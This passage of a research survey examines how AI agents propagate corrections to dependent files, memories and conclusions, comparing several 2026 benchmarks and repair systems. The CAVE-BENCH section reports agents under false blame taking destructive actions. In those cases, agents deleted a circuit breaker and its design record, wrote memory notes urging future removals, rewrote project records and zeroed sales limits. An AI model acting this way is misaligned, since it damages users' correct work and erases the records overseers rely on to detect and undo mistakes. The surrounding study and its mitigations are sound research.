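| bAbI | 76.1% | 64.5% / 79.8% | 56.4% / 80.1% |
| FOLIO | 63.1% | 30.9% / 53.5% | 81.3% / 80.9% |
| ProofWriter | 52.7% | 28.6% / 41.2% | 42.3% / 58.4% |

On three of the four tasks, the models did worse when their answer should have stayed the same. They tended to drop a conclusion when they dropped one of its supports, even if another support was enough. In an agent, this would lead to over-editing. Telling the models to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy in these cases by only 3.2 percentage points on average. Training on a task raised it by 32 to 53 points on that task, but training on the candidate task raised it by only 2 to 6 points on the others.

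The two studies agree more than their headline results suggest. Both tested Qwen3-4B on ProofWriter problems in which removing a fact should change the answer. It got none right in Dhanda's test and 15% right in Park and colleagues' test. On the candidate task, it changed its answer correctly every time. Whether a model keeps an old conclusion therefore depends heavily on the task, and "inertia" is too simple a general description.

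Larger models can have the problem too. In *DERELAB* (2026), GPT-5.1 was right in only 3.5% of cases where new evidence should have changed a "yes" to a "no", while the much smaller Gemma-4-12B showed only a slight bias towards its earlier answers.

These tests check only answers, but an agent also has to change files. If an agent can correctly say what a chart should now show but leaves it unchanged, faulty reasoning is not the cause. Sometimes the change never reaches the model. In *MEME* (2026), some memory systems failed to retrieve the change, while others retrieved it but the model still gave the old value. Better reasoning could help only when the change was retrieved.

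### The model adds the new fact beside the old one

In *Accretive Editing* (2026), the software developer Justin Fuller describes a habit he has noticed in AI writing tools. His documentation stated that a project could authenticate with Amazon Bedrock. When he replaced Bedrock with another service, LiteLLM, Claude changed the sentence to "This project can authenticate with LiteLLM but no longer supports Amazon Bedrock."

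The new sentence is true, but it keeps a detail that most readers no longer need, and a search for "Bedrock" will still find it. The habit does more harm if the model puts the new statement in a different paragraph and leaves the old statement unchanged.

Fuller suggests, though he says he is speculating, that the model predicts a continuation from both the old text and the new instruction, so both names tend to appear in the result. Asking for shorter text only produced a shorter phrase with both names, such as "LiteLLM, not Amazon Bedrock". He recommends telling the model to replace obsolete text so that the document reads as if it had been right from the start. The remedies he tried reduced the problem but did not end it.

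*Lost with a Map* (2026) is consistent with part of this idea. It measured how much eight models' answers depended on the old and new mentions of a value by hiding each mention in turn. Just after an update, all eight depended more on the new mention. Four turns later, four depended more on the old mention, and the other four showed no clear difference. An old value can therefore keep influencing a model after a correction, but the experiment did not involve editing documents. A direct test would count how often models and people keep the obsolete statement when they make the same edit. Fuller gives one example but no such count.

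### Finding an error without outside feedback

An agent working alone has to notice an error before it can correct it. In 2023, methods such as Reflexion had models revise their work after a failure, typically using a signal from outside the model. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2024), Huang and colleagues found that the models they tested, which are now several generations old, generally did not improve when asked to review their reasoning without such a signal, and sometimes got worse.

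The FeatureArc results from October 2026 show that current agents still rarely notice their own errors. Each agent kept the same session and files from one stage of a feature to the next, and nobody told it whether its earlier stages had passed the hidden tests. After failing a stage, the agents went through the stages that followed without noticing the error 94.9% of the time. The rate was lowest for Hunyuan 4 Preview, at 90.2%, and highest for Grok 4.7, at 99.0%. Three language models judged whether an agent had noticed its error, and a human reviewer agreed with them in 56 of 60 sampled cases.

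The agents did notice an earlier error in 50 stages, and they repaired it in 34 of those. This suggests that noticing an error is a much bigger obstacle than repairing it. However, the label does not show whether the agent also corrected everything that depended on the faulty code.

The agents' own tests gave them little warning of errors. The hidden tests for new behaviour passed in 50.4% of all stages, 52.7% of stages that ended with the agent's own test passing, and 24.5% of stages after a failed stage. The instructions for each stage described only the next extension, so these figures measure how often agents notice errors unprompted. An explicit request to review earlier work might produce better results.

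### Whether people leave the same things undone

Fuller believes that people delete and rewrite outdated statements when they update a document. *XAgent* (2026) similarly claims that programmers typically find the underlying cause of a bug and write a fix that goes beyond the reported problem.

Human developers also leave fixes incomplete. *An Empirical Study of Supplementary Bug Fixes* (2012), by Jihun Park, Miryung Kim and colleagues, found that between 22% and 33% of resolved bugs in Mozilla and two parts of the Eclipse programming environment had needed more than one attempt. The causes included failing to carry a change over to related code and leaving a reorganisation of code unfinished. Shang and colleagues observe that developers often struggle to find every test that a change affects.

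Agents sometimes extend a fix. XAgent gives the example of a bug in Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, that stopped a style from loading. The agent tested a second way of loading the style as well as the reported one, and its fix covered both. In one WideSWE task, an agent compared the code it had written for two repositories, noticed a difference and corrected it. Both people and AI agents can therefore extend fixes without being told to, although people may do it more often.

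The coding benchmarks can't show whether developers or agents are more thorough, because they treat developers' finished work as the correct answer. Pan and colleagues required the developers' changes to pass the tests, which excluded many fixes that the developers got wrong. Wang and colleagues built the WideSWE tasks from linked pull requests, which developers could write and revise over time, while an agent had one run to make all the changes. A fair comparison would give developers and agents the same error, files and amount of time, and then count the places that each left uncorrected.

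## Confirming the error and finding everything that depends on it

Before an agent propagates a correction, it has to confirm that the correction is right and list the items that depend on the corrected fact.

Confirming a correction matters most when an agent updates every copy of a figure, because if the change is wrong, the files still agree with each other and nothing in them points to the mistake. If the agent wrongly changed only one copy, a reader might notice that it disagreed with the others. In the California electricity task, the agent can check the analyst's correction by recalculating the total from the raw records, which would reveal whether the analyst had mistyped it.

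### When the correction is false

Sometimes the agent has no such record to check. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, September 2026) tested what agents do when someone falsely blames their correct work for a problem. Its benchmark, CAVE-BENCH, has 365 tasks in six areas, including coding, file handling and banking. In 172 tasks, the agent inherits finished work and records that justify it. In the other 193, the agent does the work itself, and the benchmark counts only the runs in which it gets the work right.

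Then a message, a project file or a misleading log makes it look as if the work has caused a problem. It never has, but the evidence for that is somewhere the agent can't look, such as a supplier's dashboard. The agent should leave the work alone and ask for the evidence.

A program measures harm by replaying a fixed set of events on what the agent leaves behind and calculating the fraction that fail. In one task, the correct work is a function that splits sums of money without losing a cent. The replay splits 17 sums, 12 equally and 5 by weight, so an agent that breaks only the weighted splits causes harm of 5/17, or 0.29. The *over-correction rate* is the share of runs with any harm. Mao and colleagues also calculate an overall CAVE score, the mean of three severity scores from 0 to 100: how far the agent accepted the blame, how far it failed to use the evidence, and how much harm it did.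 A language model judged the first two, and its judgments agreed with those of experts in 85% and 88% of 60 audited runs.

Across 14 models running in Claude Code, over-correction rates ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.1% for MiniMax M2.7. Claude Opus 5 damaged correct work in 19.7% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 48.2%. In more than half of the runs where Opus 5 did damage, it had cited the evidence for the existing work before changing anything.

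In some tasks, the doubt comes from session notes that the benchmark presents as the agent's own, rather than from someone accusing the agent. These tasks are the closest to an agent finding its own error, and their over-correction rate was only 11.6%, compared with 54.4% when the false claim was in the project's standing instructions or records. The tasks differ in other ways too, so the source of the doubt may not explain the whole gap.

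In one self-doubt task, the agent had correctly set sales limits of 412 rugs and 260 pans, and a note then raised the possibility that the two numbers were swapped. The agent could not check, because it had no access to the warehouse system. The model Hy3 kept both limits and opened a ticket for the check. GPT-5.6 Sol set both limits to zero as a precaution, which blocked most valid sales.

CAVE-BENCH includes a group of "cascading" tasks that test whether an agent extends a false correction to related files or controls. The over-correction rate on these tasks was 36.53%, almost the same as the 36.6% across all tasks. This rate includes damage that stayed in one place, so it doesn't measure how often agents spread the false correction. Average harm was lower than in tasks that invited a simple rollback (23 against 40 on the 100-point scale). The results therefore don't show that a false correction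 does more immediate harm when it spreads. The stronger reason for concern about spreading is that it can remove the evidence needed to undo the false correction.

In one of the cascading tasks, an agent had written a circuit breaker, code that stops calling a delivery company's system after three failures in a row. A teammate claimed that the breaker had caused the company to flag the account for abuse, and cited an earlier incident that appears nowhere in the project's history. Claude Sonnet 5 read the code, saw that the breaker reduced traffic to the company, and kept it. A Qwen model read the same files and removed the breaker, then deleted the design record that explained why it was necessary and wrote in the project's memory file that such protections should be removed after future abuse reports. The next agent to open the project would find consistent files and an instruction to repeat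 the mistake.

Claude Opus 5 did something similar in another task, where the project's records showed that a checkout program needed about 60 simultaneous connections. Opus 5 first refused to lower the connection limit from 64 without a written policy. After the teammate repeated the claim and named a section of the policy, it cut the limit to 8 and rewrote the project records to match.

Mao and colleagues instructed the agent to present new evidence from the workspace that someone else could check before undoing verified work. Across GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax M3, each running in four agent programs, this rule cut the over-correction rate from 41.9% to 13.2%. A separate safeguard blocked destructive commands when the recent transcript looked like a false confession or a failure to use the evidence. This cut the rate to 10.8%.

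Every accusation in the benchmark is false, so an agent that rejected all corrections would get a perfect over-correction rate. Nobody has measured how often the rule would block a valid correction. If the evidence for a correction is outside the workspace, the rule would delay the correction until somebody supplied that evidence. That delay is probably acceptable when an agent is about to rewrite many files.

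### Searching for the value

Once the agent has confirmed the correction, it can search for the old value. A number rarely appears in only one form, however. These are some of the forms that California's January total could take:

| Form | Wrong version | Correct version |
|---|---|---|
| Stored in a worksheet cell | 20705477 | 20075477 |
| Written in full | 20,705,477 MWh | 20,075,477 MWh |
| Rounded in a sentence | 20.7 million MWh | 20.1 million MWh |
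| Converted to terawatt-hours | 20.71 TWh | 20.08 TWh |
| Rounded on a chart label | 21 million | 20 million |
| Compared with February | down 14% | down 12% |

A search for "20,705,477" finds only the second row. The agent could search for the first five forms if it thought of them all, but the last doesn't contain the total in any format. To find it, the agent has to guess what someone might have calculated from the total and work out the old result. Searching for numbers also won't find a conclusion such as "January demand was unusually high."

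An ordinary text search over the folder will also miss copies of the error inside Word, Excel and PowerPoint files, because these files are compressed archives. The workbook embedded in a PowerPoint chart is an archive inside that archive. If someone pasted the chart as a picture, the agent has to look at it or read its text with image recognition.

Text search also returns matches unrelated to the error. For example, "21 million" may be another state's total, so the agent has to read each match in context before changing it.

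Searching for the name of the source sometimes works better than searching for the value. *Changing code you do not fully understand*, a set of UT Austin course slides, describes a project that generates lecture slides, where a search for the line that imports a shared program found 12 scripts that depended on it. That search would work whatever the scripts' output contained. It would miss a script that loaded the program in some other way, and it cannot find a number that someone copied by hand without recording its source.

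### Program analysis

Software engineers call the search for everything a change affects *change impact analysis*. Robert Arnold's *Software Change Impact Analysis* dates from 1996, and *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (2026) still cites it. Much of the work since 1996 relies on the fact that a program can parse code and determine which definition each name refers to, which it can't do with prose.

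Semantic rename is the most familiar use of this property. When a programmer renames a function in an editor, a language server (a background program that analyses the code) finds every use of that function and prepares all the edits together. It leaves alone unrelated functions with the same name. Kiro's *Refactoring made right*, a February 2026 post about Amazon's coding tool, describes giving this command to an agent. In its example, renaming `get_loose_identifier` affects four files, with eight references and three imports. An agent using text search updated the definition and two other files but missed the remaining references. The rename command updated everything in one step.

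The old name is a distinctive string, so a plain search should have found every copy. The agent probably missed some because it worked through the files one at a time and stopped early, and a better search would not have fixed that. A rename command avoids the problem because it leaves no list for the agent to work through. The post shows how the method works, but Kiro is promoting its own product and gives no success rates.

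In another of its examples, an agent moved a file and used find-and-replace to update the imports, but missed those written as a function call, `import('../components/Button')`.

A code editor normally renames one identifier at a time. If a class called `Invoice` becomes `Bill`, a variable called `invoiceTotal` keeps its old name because the language server treats it as unrelated. *Multi-Agent Coordinated Rename Refactoring* (2026) describes agents that start from a developer's rename, work out which other names should change with it, ask the developer to review the plan, and apply the changes with the editor's own tools.

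Program analysis helps much less when a value changes but all the names stay the same. *StateHarness* (2026), a system that maintains information about a project for coding agents, searches for affected code, tests and documentation when an agent changes a function's signature (its name and inputs), removes a definition or deletes a file. Editing a function's body normally doesn't start the search. A programmer who changes the definition of a late flight from 10 minutes to 15 inside a function would probably get no list of affected places, even though this kind of change leaves silent errors behind.

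Recent systems add a language model to narrow down the results. *Hybrid Source Code Change Impact Analysis* (2026) presents katIA, which uses program analysis to list Java code that might be affected, then has a language model refine the list using the bug report and the first changes. This could remove many false matches, but katIA covers only production code. *A Dataset and Preliminary Study of Using GPT-5 for Code-change Impact Analysis* (2025) likewise prompts the model to leave out tests and all Markdown and XML files. Good results on either task would not show that a model can find outdated tests or documentation.

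### Files that changed together

Version history can reveal connections that don't appear in the code. *Mining Version Histories to Guide Software Changes* (Zimmermann, Weißgerber and colleagues, 2004) introduced ROSE, a tool that looked for files and functions that programmers had often changed together. When a programmer changed one of them, ROSE suggested changing the others, partly to prevent errors from incomplete changes.

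After an initial change, ROSE correctly predicted 26% of the other files that needed changing and 15% of the specific functions or variables. Those rates are low for an agent that needs a complete list. But ROSE could find links that program analysis can't detect, such as one between a function and a configuration file that developers always edit together. In a later version of the study, of eight open-source projects, Zimmermann and colleagues found that the predictions worked best for changes to existing software.

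The method cannot find links between new files, because they have little or no change history. An agent that writes a report, a chart and a summary in one session may save them only once, or never put them under version control. ROSE would also find no link between a setting and the manual if developers had always forgotten to update the manual when they changed the setting.

### Dependency graphs and LEDGER

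A dependency graph can list dependents that share no text, names or history with the source, if someone has recorded the links. Programmers have long kept such graphs for Make, a tool that rebuilds files when the files they came from change. In the UT Austin project, the graph lacked links from shared files to the slide decks. The slides warn against repairing the link for one deck and leaving 11 others wrong, and they recommend testing a link directly. The programmer marks a source file as changed and has Make list what it would rebuild, then does the same with an unrelated file to confirm that Make would rebuild nothing. Rebuilding the whole project would not reveal a missing link, because Make would rebuild every file anyway.

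Few people write a dependency graph for a report. Wang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *LEDGER*, had language models build one. LEDGER, a Microsoft system, splits a document into units such as sections, paragraphs, figures and equations, and connects them with four types of edge:

| Edge | Meaning | How LEDGER finds it |
|---|---|---|
| REFERENCES | One unit names another, as in "see Theorem 2" | A language model extracts the shortest phrase that names the other unit, and the system checks that the unit exists |
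| DEPENDS | One unit makes sense only if the reader has seen another | A language model considers whether the later unit would become unclear if the earlier one were gone |
| CONTAINS | A section includes a paragraph or figure | The document's structure supplies it |
| RELATED | Two units are about similar topics | The system compares numerical representations of their summaries and adds an edge if the similarity is above 0.7 and no REFERENCES or DEPENDS edge exists |

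When a user asks for an edit, LEDGER selects what the editing model will read in four steps:

1. It finds the target, either by name or by comparing the request with the units' summaries.
2. It adds every unit directly connected to the target, including those that the target depends on and those that depend on it.
3. It ranks these units, with the target first, then units linked by REFERENCES, DEPENDS, CONTAINS and RELATED edges in that order.
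4. It adds units in that order until it reaches a limit, by default about 1,500 tokens (word fragments).

After the edit, LEDGER checks whether every reference from the edited units still points to something that exists. It also checks for changes in key terms that may affect dependent units, and for related units that have become less similar to the edited text. It flags possible problems for correction or review, then updates the edges around the edited units.

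Wang and colleagues give an example from a paper on hotel pricing. Theorem 2 of that paper limits how far a pricing method can fall short of the best possible revenue. The user asks for a stronger version, in which the limit is constant instead of growing slowly with the number of periods. LEDGER retrieves about 1,200 of the document's 10,000 tokens and changes the theorem and its proof, then the passages about the result in three later sections. One of those passages reports tests that supported the old limit. LEDGER rewords it to match the new limit, but its checks compare only the text and can't establish that the test results support the stronger claim. The example therefore also shows why an agent has to confirm a correction before propagating it.

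Corrections that rely on the graph can miss some dependent units. Step 2 follows only direct connections, so if a chart depends on a total and a sentence depends on the chart, correcting the total brings in the chart but not necessarily the sentence. To save time, LEDGER looks for DEPENDS edges mainly between units within 5 to 10 places of each other, so it may miss the link between a figure and a conclusion many pages later. It also handles one document at a time, whereas an agent may have written the same fact into several files.

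### What the rise from 56% to 76% means

Across six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, average consistency rose from 56.59% with the baseline to 76.48% with LEDGER. A case counts as consistent if its references still work, its terms still match and dependent sections don't contradict each other. LEDGER did best when adding content or updating cross-references (88% and 86%) and worst when reorganising sections (54%).

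The baseline makes this comparison hard to interpret. It gives the model the whole document but changes only the section the user named. If the user revises a definition in Section 2 that Section 5 uses, the baseline can't update Section 5, even if the model detects that it needs updating. Wang and colleagues list LEDGER as also changing only the targeted section, but in the theorem example it edits several others. If it did so throughout the benchmark, part of the 20-point gain came from being allowed to edit the dependent sections, and only the rest came from finding them.

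A fairer baseline would read the whole document and could edit any part of it. The closest test to this kept LEDGER's other components but gave the model the full document instead of a selection. Consistency was 68%, about 8 points below the complete system. Removing the dependency tracking lowered consistency to 62%. These results suggest that the graph helps, but less than the headline figure implies.

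Other numbers in the paper conflict. An edit passes overall only if it meets every criterion, including consistency, so the pass rate should not be higher than the consistency score, but LEDGER's pass rate of 78.06% is. The baseline supposedly reads whole documents, the shortest of which have about 5,000 tokens, yet the paper lists its average as 1,822 tokens per edit.

The number of test cases is also unclear. Wang and colleagues give a total of 1,900, but the six categories in their main text add up to 880. A more detailed table in the appendix adds up to 1,900, including 780 cases that repeat the same edits on documents of different lengths. However, the itemised description of those 780 cases accounts for only 200 (100 local edits, 50 cross-reference edits and 50 structural ones), which would bring the total to 1,320. Wang and colleagues say that the main text leaves out some subcategories,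 which explains part of the difference but not the missing 580 cases.

The benchmark's documents are synthetic, and a program inserted many of the references from templates such as "as shown in Figure X". An agent's own reports are likely to contain more restatements that lack such phrases and are harder to find. The user also specifies each edit, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent can notice its own error.

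For a short document, an agent may not need to select which parts to read. *LLM-Driven Cost-Effective Requirements Change Impact Analysis* (2025) asked language models which of a project's written requirements a change would affect. Giving the model all the requirements at once worked better than giving it small batches or using a search to narrow them down. When everything fits in the context, an agent could reasonably read all of it and use a dependency graph to make sure it considers each known dependent.

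### The arithmetic of missed items

Even a fairly good search usually misses something when a fact has several dependents. If a search finds each dependent with probability *p*, and finding one doesn't affect the chance of finding another, the probability of finding all *n* is *p* to the power *n*. The simple search program in TEBench found 66% of the affected tests. At that rate, the chance of finding all of five dependents is

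0.66 × 0.66 × 0.66 × 0.66 × 0.66 = 0.125

or about 13%. On average the search would miss 1.7 of the five.

| Chance of finding each dependent | All of 2 found | All of 5 found | All of 12 found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 44% | 13% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 81% | 59% | 28% |
| 98% | 96% | 90% | 78% |

The independence assumption is rarely exactly true. If all five dependents contain the same string, one search will find either all of them or none, so the chance of a complete list is 66%. The assumption is closer to true when the dependents are in a mixture of files and forms.

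Combining methods improves the chance of finding every dependent. If two methods each find 66% of dependents and their misses are independent, together they find 88%, and the chance of finding all five rises from 13% to 54%. A third such method would raise it to 82%. The gain is smaller when the methods tend to miss the same dependents. For example, searching for "20.7 million" after searching for "20,705,477" still won't find the sentence about a 14% fall, but listing everything calculated from the total might.

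Combining methods also adds false matches, which already made up nearly all of what TEBench's search program flagged. An agent that edited everything on such a list would do far more damage than the original error did. A long list is fine if the agent uses it only to find places to check, then decides separately which ones need repair.

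## Deciding what to repair and in what order

Some items on a list of dependents will still be right after the correction. If an agent rewrites every item, it does unnecessary work and may introduce new errors, but if it skips an outdated item, the correction stays incomplete. Several systems from 2026 have rules for choosing which items to repair and in what order. In the experiments on these systems, a person or a program supplied the change, so the results don't show whether an agent would notice its own error.

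### Which dependents are wrong

Chae and colleagues distinguish three sets of items:

- items that depended on the fact, directly or through other items
- items whose correct value changes when the fact changes
- items whose stored value is wrong after the correction

F(old) is the value that follows from the facts before the correction, F(new) is the value that follows from the corrected facts, and y is the stored value. An item from the first set is also in the second if F(old) ≠ F(new), and in the third if y ≠ F(new). Only the third set needs repair. The second and third sets can differ when the agent wrote an item incorrectly.

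As an illustration, suppose a report contains four sentences about California's January total, which the correction lowers from 20,705,477 to 20,075,477 MWh.

| Sentence | Depends on the total? | Does its correct value change? | Wrong after the correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The total was about 20.7 million." | Yes | Yes, from 20.7 to 20.1 million | Yes |
| "The total was above 20 million." | Yes | No, it is true either way | No |
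| "The total was above 20.5 million." | Yes | Yes, from true to false | Yes |
| "The total was below 20 million." | Yes | No, it is false either way | Yes |

The last sentence was already wrong before the correction, so an agent that looked only for what the correction had changed would miss it. Comparing each sentence with the new total would catch the error. A correction can also accidentally make a wrong sentence true, as it would have here if the agent had wrongly written "below 20.5 million".

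Chae and colleagues measured the three sets in 50 simulated runs of a supply-chain assistant. In each run, the assistant received 24 facts, such as whether a port was open, and 6 of them were wrong. A language model combined the facts to answer yes-or-no questions, then stored its answers for use in later questions. Twenty steps after each fact arrived, a program checked it and replaced it if it was wrong. With DeepSeek Flash as the model, a stored answer depended on a corrected fact in 2,630 cases, and the answer was wrong in only 682 of them (26%).

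Leaving the wrong answers in memory caused the fall in accuracy mentioned earlier, from 0.996 to 0.907 over 462 later questions. Replacing them with unrelated conclusions of the same length raised accuracy to 0.991, so the improvement did not come from having less text in memory.

With GPT-5.6 Luna, removing every dependent conclusion without replacing any led to 0.71 errors per run on the final questions, compared with 0.53 without any repair. Later questions presumably needed some of the removed conclusions.

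GPT-5.6 Luna also made a few mistakes of its own, like the "below 20 million" sentence. In one run, a project was ready to launch if at least two of four conditions held. Two held, but the model stored "no", and the system recorded the two failed conditions as support for that answer. One of them had failed only because of a wrong fact. When the program corrected that fact, the system rechecked the answer and changed it to "yes". This fixed the model's own error, but only because the answer happened to be linked to a fact that the program later corrected.

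### Certificates

After a correction, an agent can recheck fewer conclusions if it has recorded only the inputs that were enough to settle each one. Suppose a conclusion holds if A or B is true, and both are true. A alone is enough, so the set {A} is a *certificate*, meaning a set of inputs whose values fix the conclusion whatever the other inputs are. If someone later corrects B to false, the agent can leave the conclusion alone. If someone instead corrects A to false, the agent has to check B. Since B is still true, the conclusion stands, and the agent records {B} as the new certificate. If A and B had both been false, the certificate would have needed both, because either one could have made the conclusion true.

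Recording an input only if changing it alone would change the conclusion can miss dependencies. If a conclusion holds when A or B is true, and both are true, this rule records neither. If A and then B turn out to be false, the conclusion is stale but no link leads to it. When Chae and colleagues tried this rule, about 15% of the answers that had depended on a wrong fact were still wrong at the end.

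They prove that certificates keep a memory consistent under four conditions:

1. The dependencies stay fixed, and each rule always gives the same result for the same inputs.
2. The agent worked out each stored value correctly from the values it had at the time.
3. The recorded links for each value include a certificate.
4. After each correction, the system invalidates everything it can reach from the corrected fact along recorded links. It then re-derives those items in dependency order from the current values of all their inputs, including inputs outside the certificate, and records new certificates.

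Every stored value then agrees with the facts in memory, whatever order the corrections arrive in, even if several arrive together. Facts that nobody has corrected yet can still be wrong.

The supply-chain runs averaged 10.8 re-derivations per run when every dependency was tracked. Three kinds of selective tracking averaged between 4.6 and 6.0, which is 44% to 57% fewer. On the final questions, GPT-5.6 Luna made 0.04 to 0.05 errors per run with selective tracking and 0.02 with full tracking, while DeepSeek Flash made none with either. In one selective version, a language model chose the links without any instruction about certificates, but they contained a certificate more than 99.8% of the time. The same number of links chosen at random reached only about 65% of the wrong answers.

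These savings depend on conclusions having more support than they need. A sum has no spare support, so any certificate for California's total must include every record in that total. On a public benchmark of chained lookups, between 94% and 100% of the affected intermediate answers changed after a correction, which left little to skip. An agent can also lose the savings by storing a paragraph of prose as one item, because a correction to any of its claims then reopens the whole paragraph. Claims stored separately can each have their own certificate.

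Having a model choose the links afterwards can use more tokens than it saves. DeepSeek Flash used about 100,000 tokens per run to choose them, which saved roughly 2,500 tokens of repair work at most. Having a program log the links took 1.8 milliseconds and 384 bytes per run. An agent should therefore save the links as it works, including any it is unsure about. In these tests, extra links caused more re-derivations but no missed repairs, while losing 10% of the true links meant that repairs didn't reach 15% of the wrong answers.

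Chae and colleagues also tested a rule that needs no certificates. The system re-derives the direct dependents of the corrected fact, then continues only from those whose values changed. This took 6.8 re-derivations per run and was about as accurate as selective tracking. The rule is easy to apply to files, since a chart needs no work if the recalculated table behind it is unchanged. But it needs a complete list of direct dependents, and it can stop before reaching an item that was wrong for another reason.

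### Withdrawing everything first

MEMOREPAIR, the system that Zhao and colleagues built, withdraws all the dependents before it finds out which of them are wrong. Its procedure has five steps:

1. It follows the recorded links from the corrected item and stops the agent from using anything they lead to.
2. It chooses a repair method for each dependent. It recalculates results that a program can reproduce, regenerates summaries and procedures from sources that are still valid, and updates the weights of skills that are neural networks. It gives up on items that no longer have enough support.
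3. It selects the repairs that are worth their cost.
4. It rebuilds the selected items in dependency order, so that each one uses inputs that are already correct.
5. It validates each rebuilt item and puts it back into use only if it passes. Items that fail stay withdrawn, along with anything that needs them.

For the third step, let x be 1 for an item that the system repairs and 0 for one that it doesn't, w the value of having the item back, and c the cost of repairing it. The system chooses the values of x that maximise

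Σ wᵢxᵢ − λ Σ cᵢxᵢ

which is the total value of the repairs minus λ times their total cost. A higher λ makes the system less willing to pay for repairs. It can't choose an item that it has no way to rebuild, and if item i needs a repaired version of item j, then xᵢ ≤ xⱼ, so it can't choose i without j. A standard network algorithm, minimum cut, finds the best choice exactly.

In an example with invented numbers, a conclusion has a value of 3 and a repair cost of 2, and it depends on a table with a value of 0.5 and a repair cost of 5. With λ at 0.3, the setting in the main experiments, the conclusion contributes 3 − 0.6 = 2.4 and the table contributes 0.5 − 1.5 = −1. The sum is positive, so the system repairs both. With λ at 0.6, the contributions are 1.8 and −2.5. The sum is negative, so both stay withdrawn.

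Zhao and colleagues tested the system on records of tool use (ToolBench) and long, memory-dependent tasks (MemoryArena). The table shows the share of potentially repairable items that returned to use. It also shows the effort spent on repairs, where 1 is the effort of attempting every possible repair.

| Event | Restored by attempting every repair | Restored by MEMOREPAIR | MEMOREPAIR's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
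| ToolBench: correction | 48.8% | 45.1% | 0.57 |
| ToolBench: deletion | 24.6% | 22.4% | 0.61 |
| ToolBench: change of tool or interface | 38.7% | 36.5% | 0.66 |
| MemoryArena: correction | 35.6% | 33.1% | 0.76 |
| MemoryArena: deletion | 5.5% | 5.1% | 0.62 |
| MemoryArena: change of tool or interface | 18.4% | 17.0% | 0.64 |

MEMOREPAIR restored over 90% as many items as the exhaustive method at 57% to 76% of the cost. But even after corrections, more than half of the items stayed withdrawn, and some may have been correct all along, like the sentence "above 20 million".

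No affected item remained in use after repair, whereas six ordinary memory systems left between 70% and 94% of them in use. The design guarantees this result only if the provenance records are complete. When Zhao and colleagues removed 1% of the provenance links, 17.7% of the affected items stayed in use, and removing 5% left 61.8% in use. These losses are far larger than those in the supply-chain runs, so the harm from a missing link probably depends on how many items are downstream of it.

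The evidence that withdrawal alone helps is weak. In the ToolBench corrections, withdrawing everything and rebuilding nothing had a task score of −1.96, compared with −2.78 for doing nothing. But Zhao and colleagues calculated this score from the number of missing and stale items each task used, with a larger penalty for stale items. In the supply-chain runs, where a model had to answer questions, withdrawal without rebuilding caused more errors than no repair.

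Validating rebuilt items required more than one kind of check. Checking only their format let 88.6% of the bad ones through, and checking only their task performance let 29.8% through, while the full set of checks let none through.

Repairs took about half as long when the agent didn't withdraw stale items first, but it could still use those items until the repairs were done. Whether withdrawal is worth the delay depends on who might use the item in the meantime. An agent correcting a chart in slides for a meeting in an hour could reasonably hold the deck back until the chart is right, but leave an old archive copy available with a warning.

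### Asking a model about each item, or only about the change

*Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision* (Chowdhury, 2026) compares two designs for agents whose user changes their mind partway through a task. In one, a language model decides separately what to do with each dependent item. In the other, the model specifies the change once and a program works out the consequences.

In Chowdhury's example, an agent has searched for hotels, filtered them by location, and then filtered the remaining ones by rating. The user then asks for a hotel near the airport. Both filter results are now stale, because the rating filter was applied to the old list of locations. A model that checks the rating filter alone wrongly keeps its result, because the rating requirement hasn't changed.

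Chowdhury proves that no fixed rule based only on the step itself can always decide correctly whether to redo it. When a step's own requirement hasn't changed, its input may still be stale, and the step looks the same either way. The rule must therefore treat both cases alike, so it will either keep a result built on stale input or needlessly redo one built on valid input.

The next table gives results for 188 artificial tasks with 631 steps in total. The percentages show how much each model saved over starting again, as a share of the possible saving. The numbers in brackets show how many stale results it reused.

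| What the model does | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges each step alone | 28% (30) | 0% (0) | 4% (1) |
| Judges each step, knowing the state of its inputs | 52% (2) | 60% (17) | 15% (0) |
| Says once what changed, and a program does the rest | 100% (0) | 100% (0) | 100% (0) |

On a set of travel-planning tasks, the best possible reuse of earlier work saved 43% compared with starting again. GPT-4o achieved 44% of that saving when it judged each step and 90% when it only classified the change, even with requests paraphrased to be less explicit.

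Judging each step separately can work well. On a third set of tasks, GPT-4o achieved 98.5% of the possible saving that way and kept one stale result in 150 tasks. The models tested are also old, and a current one might do much better. Asking a single question is risky too, because the program applies one wrong answer to every item. In the travel tasks, every wrong answer led to extra work rather than stale results.

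A program can follow links, but it can't tell whether "January demand was unusually high" is still a fair description. StateGraph, the system in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*, has a model judge the links instead of the items. For each possible link, it asks the model whether the second statement would still hold if the first were no longer valid. A link is strict if the second statement would fail, and weak if the first only adds support. If the second statement would be unaffected, there is no link. After a change, a program follows the links and applies these rules:

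| Link to the changed item | Does other support remain? | What happens to the dependent |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | No | Marked as stale or due for recalculation |
| Strict | Yes | Kept, on the basis of the other support |
| Weak | No | Marked as uncertain |
| Weak | Yes | Kept |

In one test, a customer changed a parcel's address from 12 Elm Street to 88 Oak Avenue. The courier label used the old address, the Thursday delivery estimate was based on the label's route, and an email announcing the delivery was waiting to go out. StateGraph marked all three as stale and blocked the email. It kept a handwritten gift note, which didn't depend on the address.

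On the 40 test cases in which a change had knock-on effects, StateGraph identified the invalidated dependents with an F1 of 79.5%. A model that read the full history and revised the items without a graph scored 46.7%. The gap was widest for chains of three or more steps (75.1% against 25.7%). When StateGraph marked everything it reached as stale, its F1 fell to 62.8%, and it wrongly invalidated 25% of the items that should have stayed, up from 5.2%. The evidence is preliminary, since the researchers wrote the cases themselves and did not test statistical significance. The same model also judges the links and looks for other support, so it can repeat a mistake.

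When one of an item's sources is faulty, the other sources justify keeping the item only if they support all of it. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that repairs an agent's failed run after someone has identified the faulty memories. Its rule is looser: it keeps a claim or plan if any one of its sources is unaffected. The system can therefore keep a plan that sets a destination and a budget because the evidence for the destination is good, even if the budget came from a faulty memory. When Chae and colleagues adapted this rule for their supply-chain runs, it repaired nothing, because every stored answer had at least one unaffected input.

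### How much to repair

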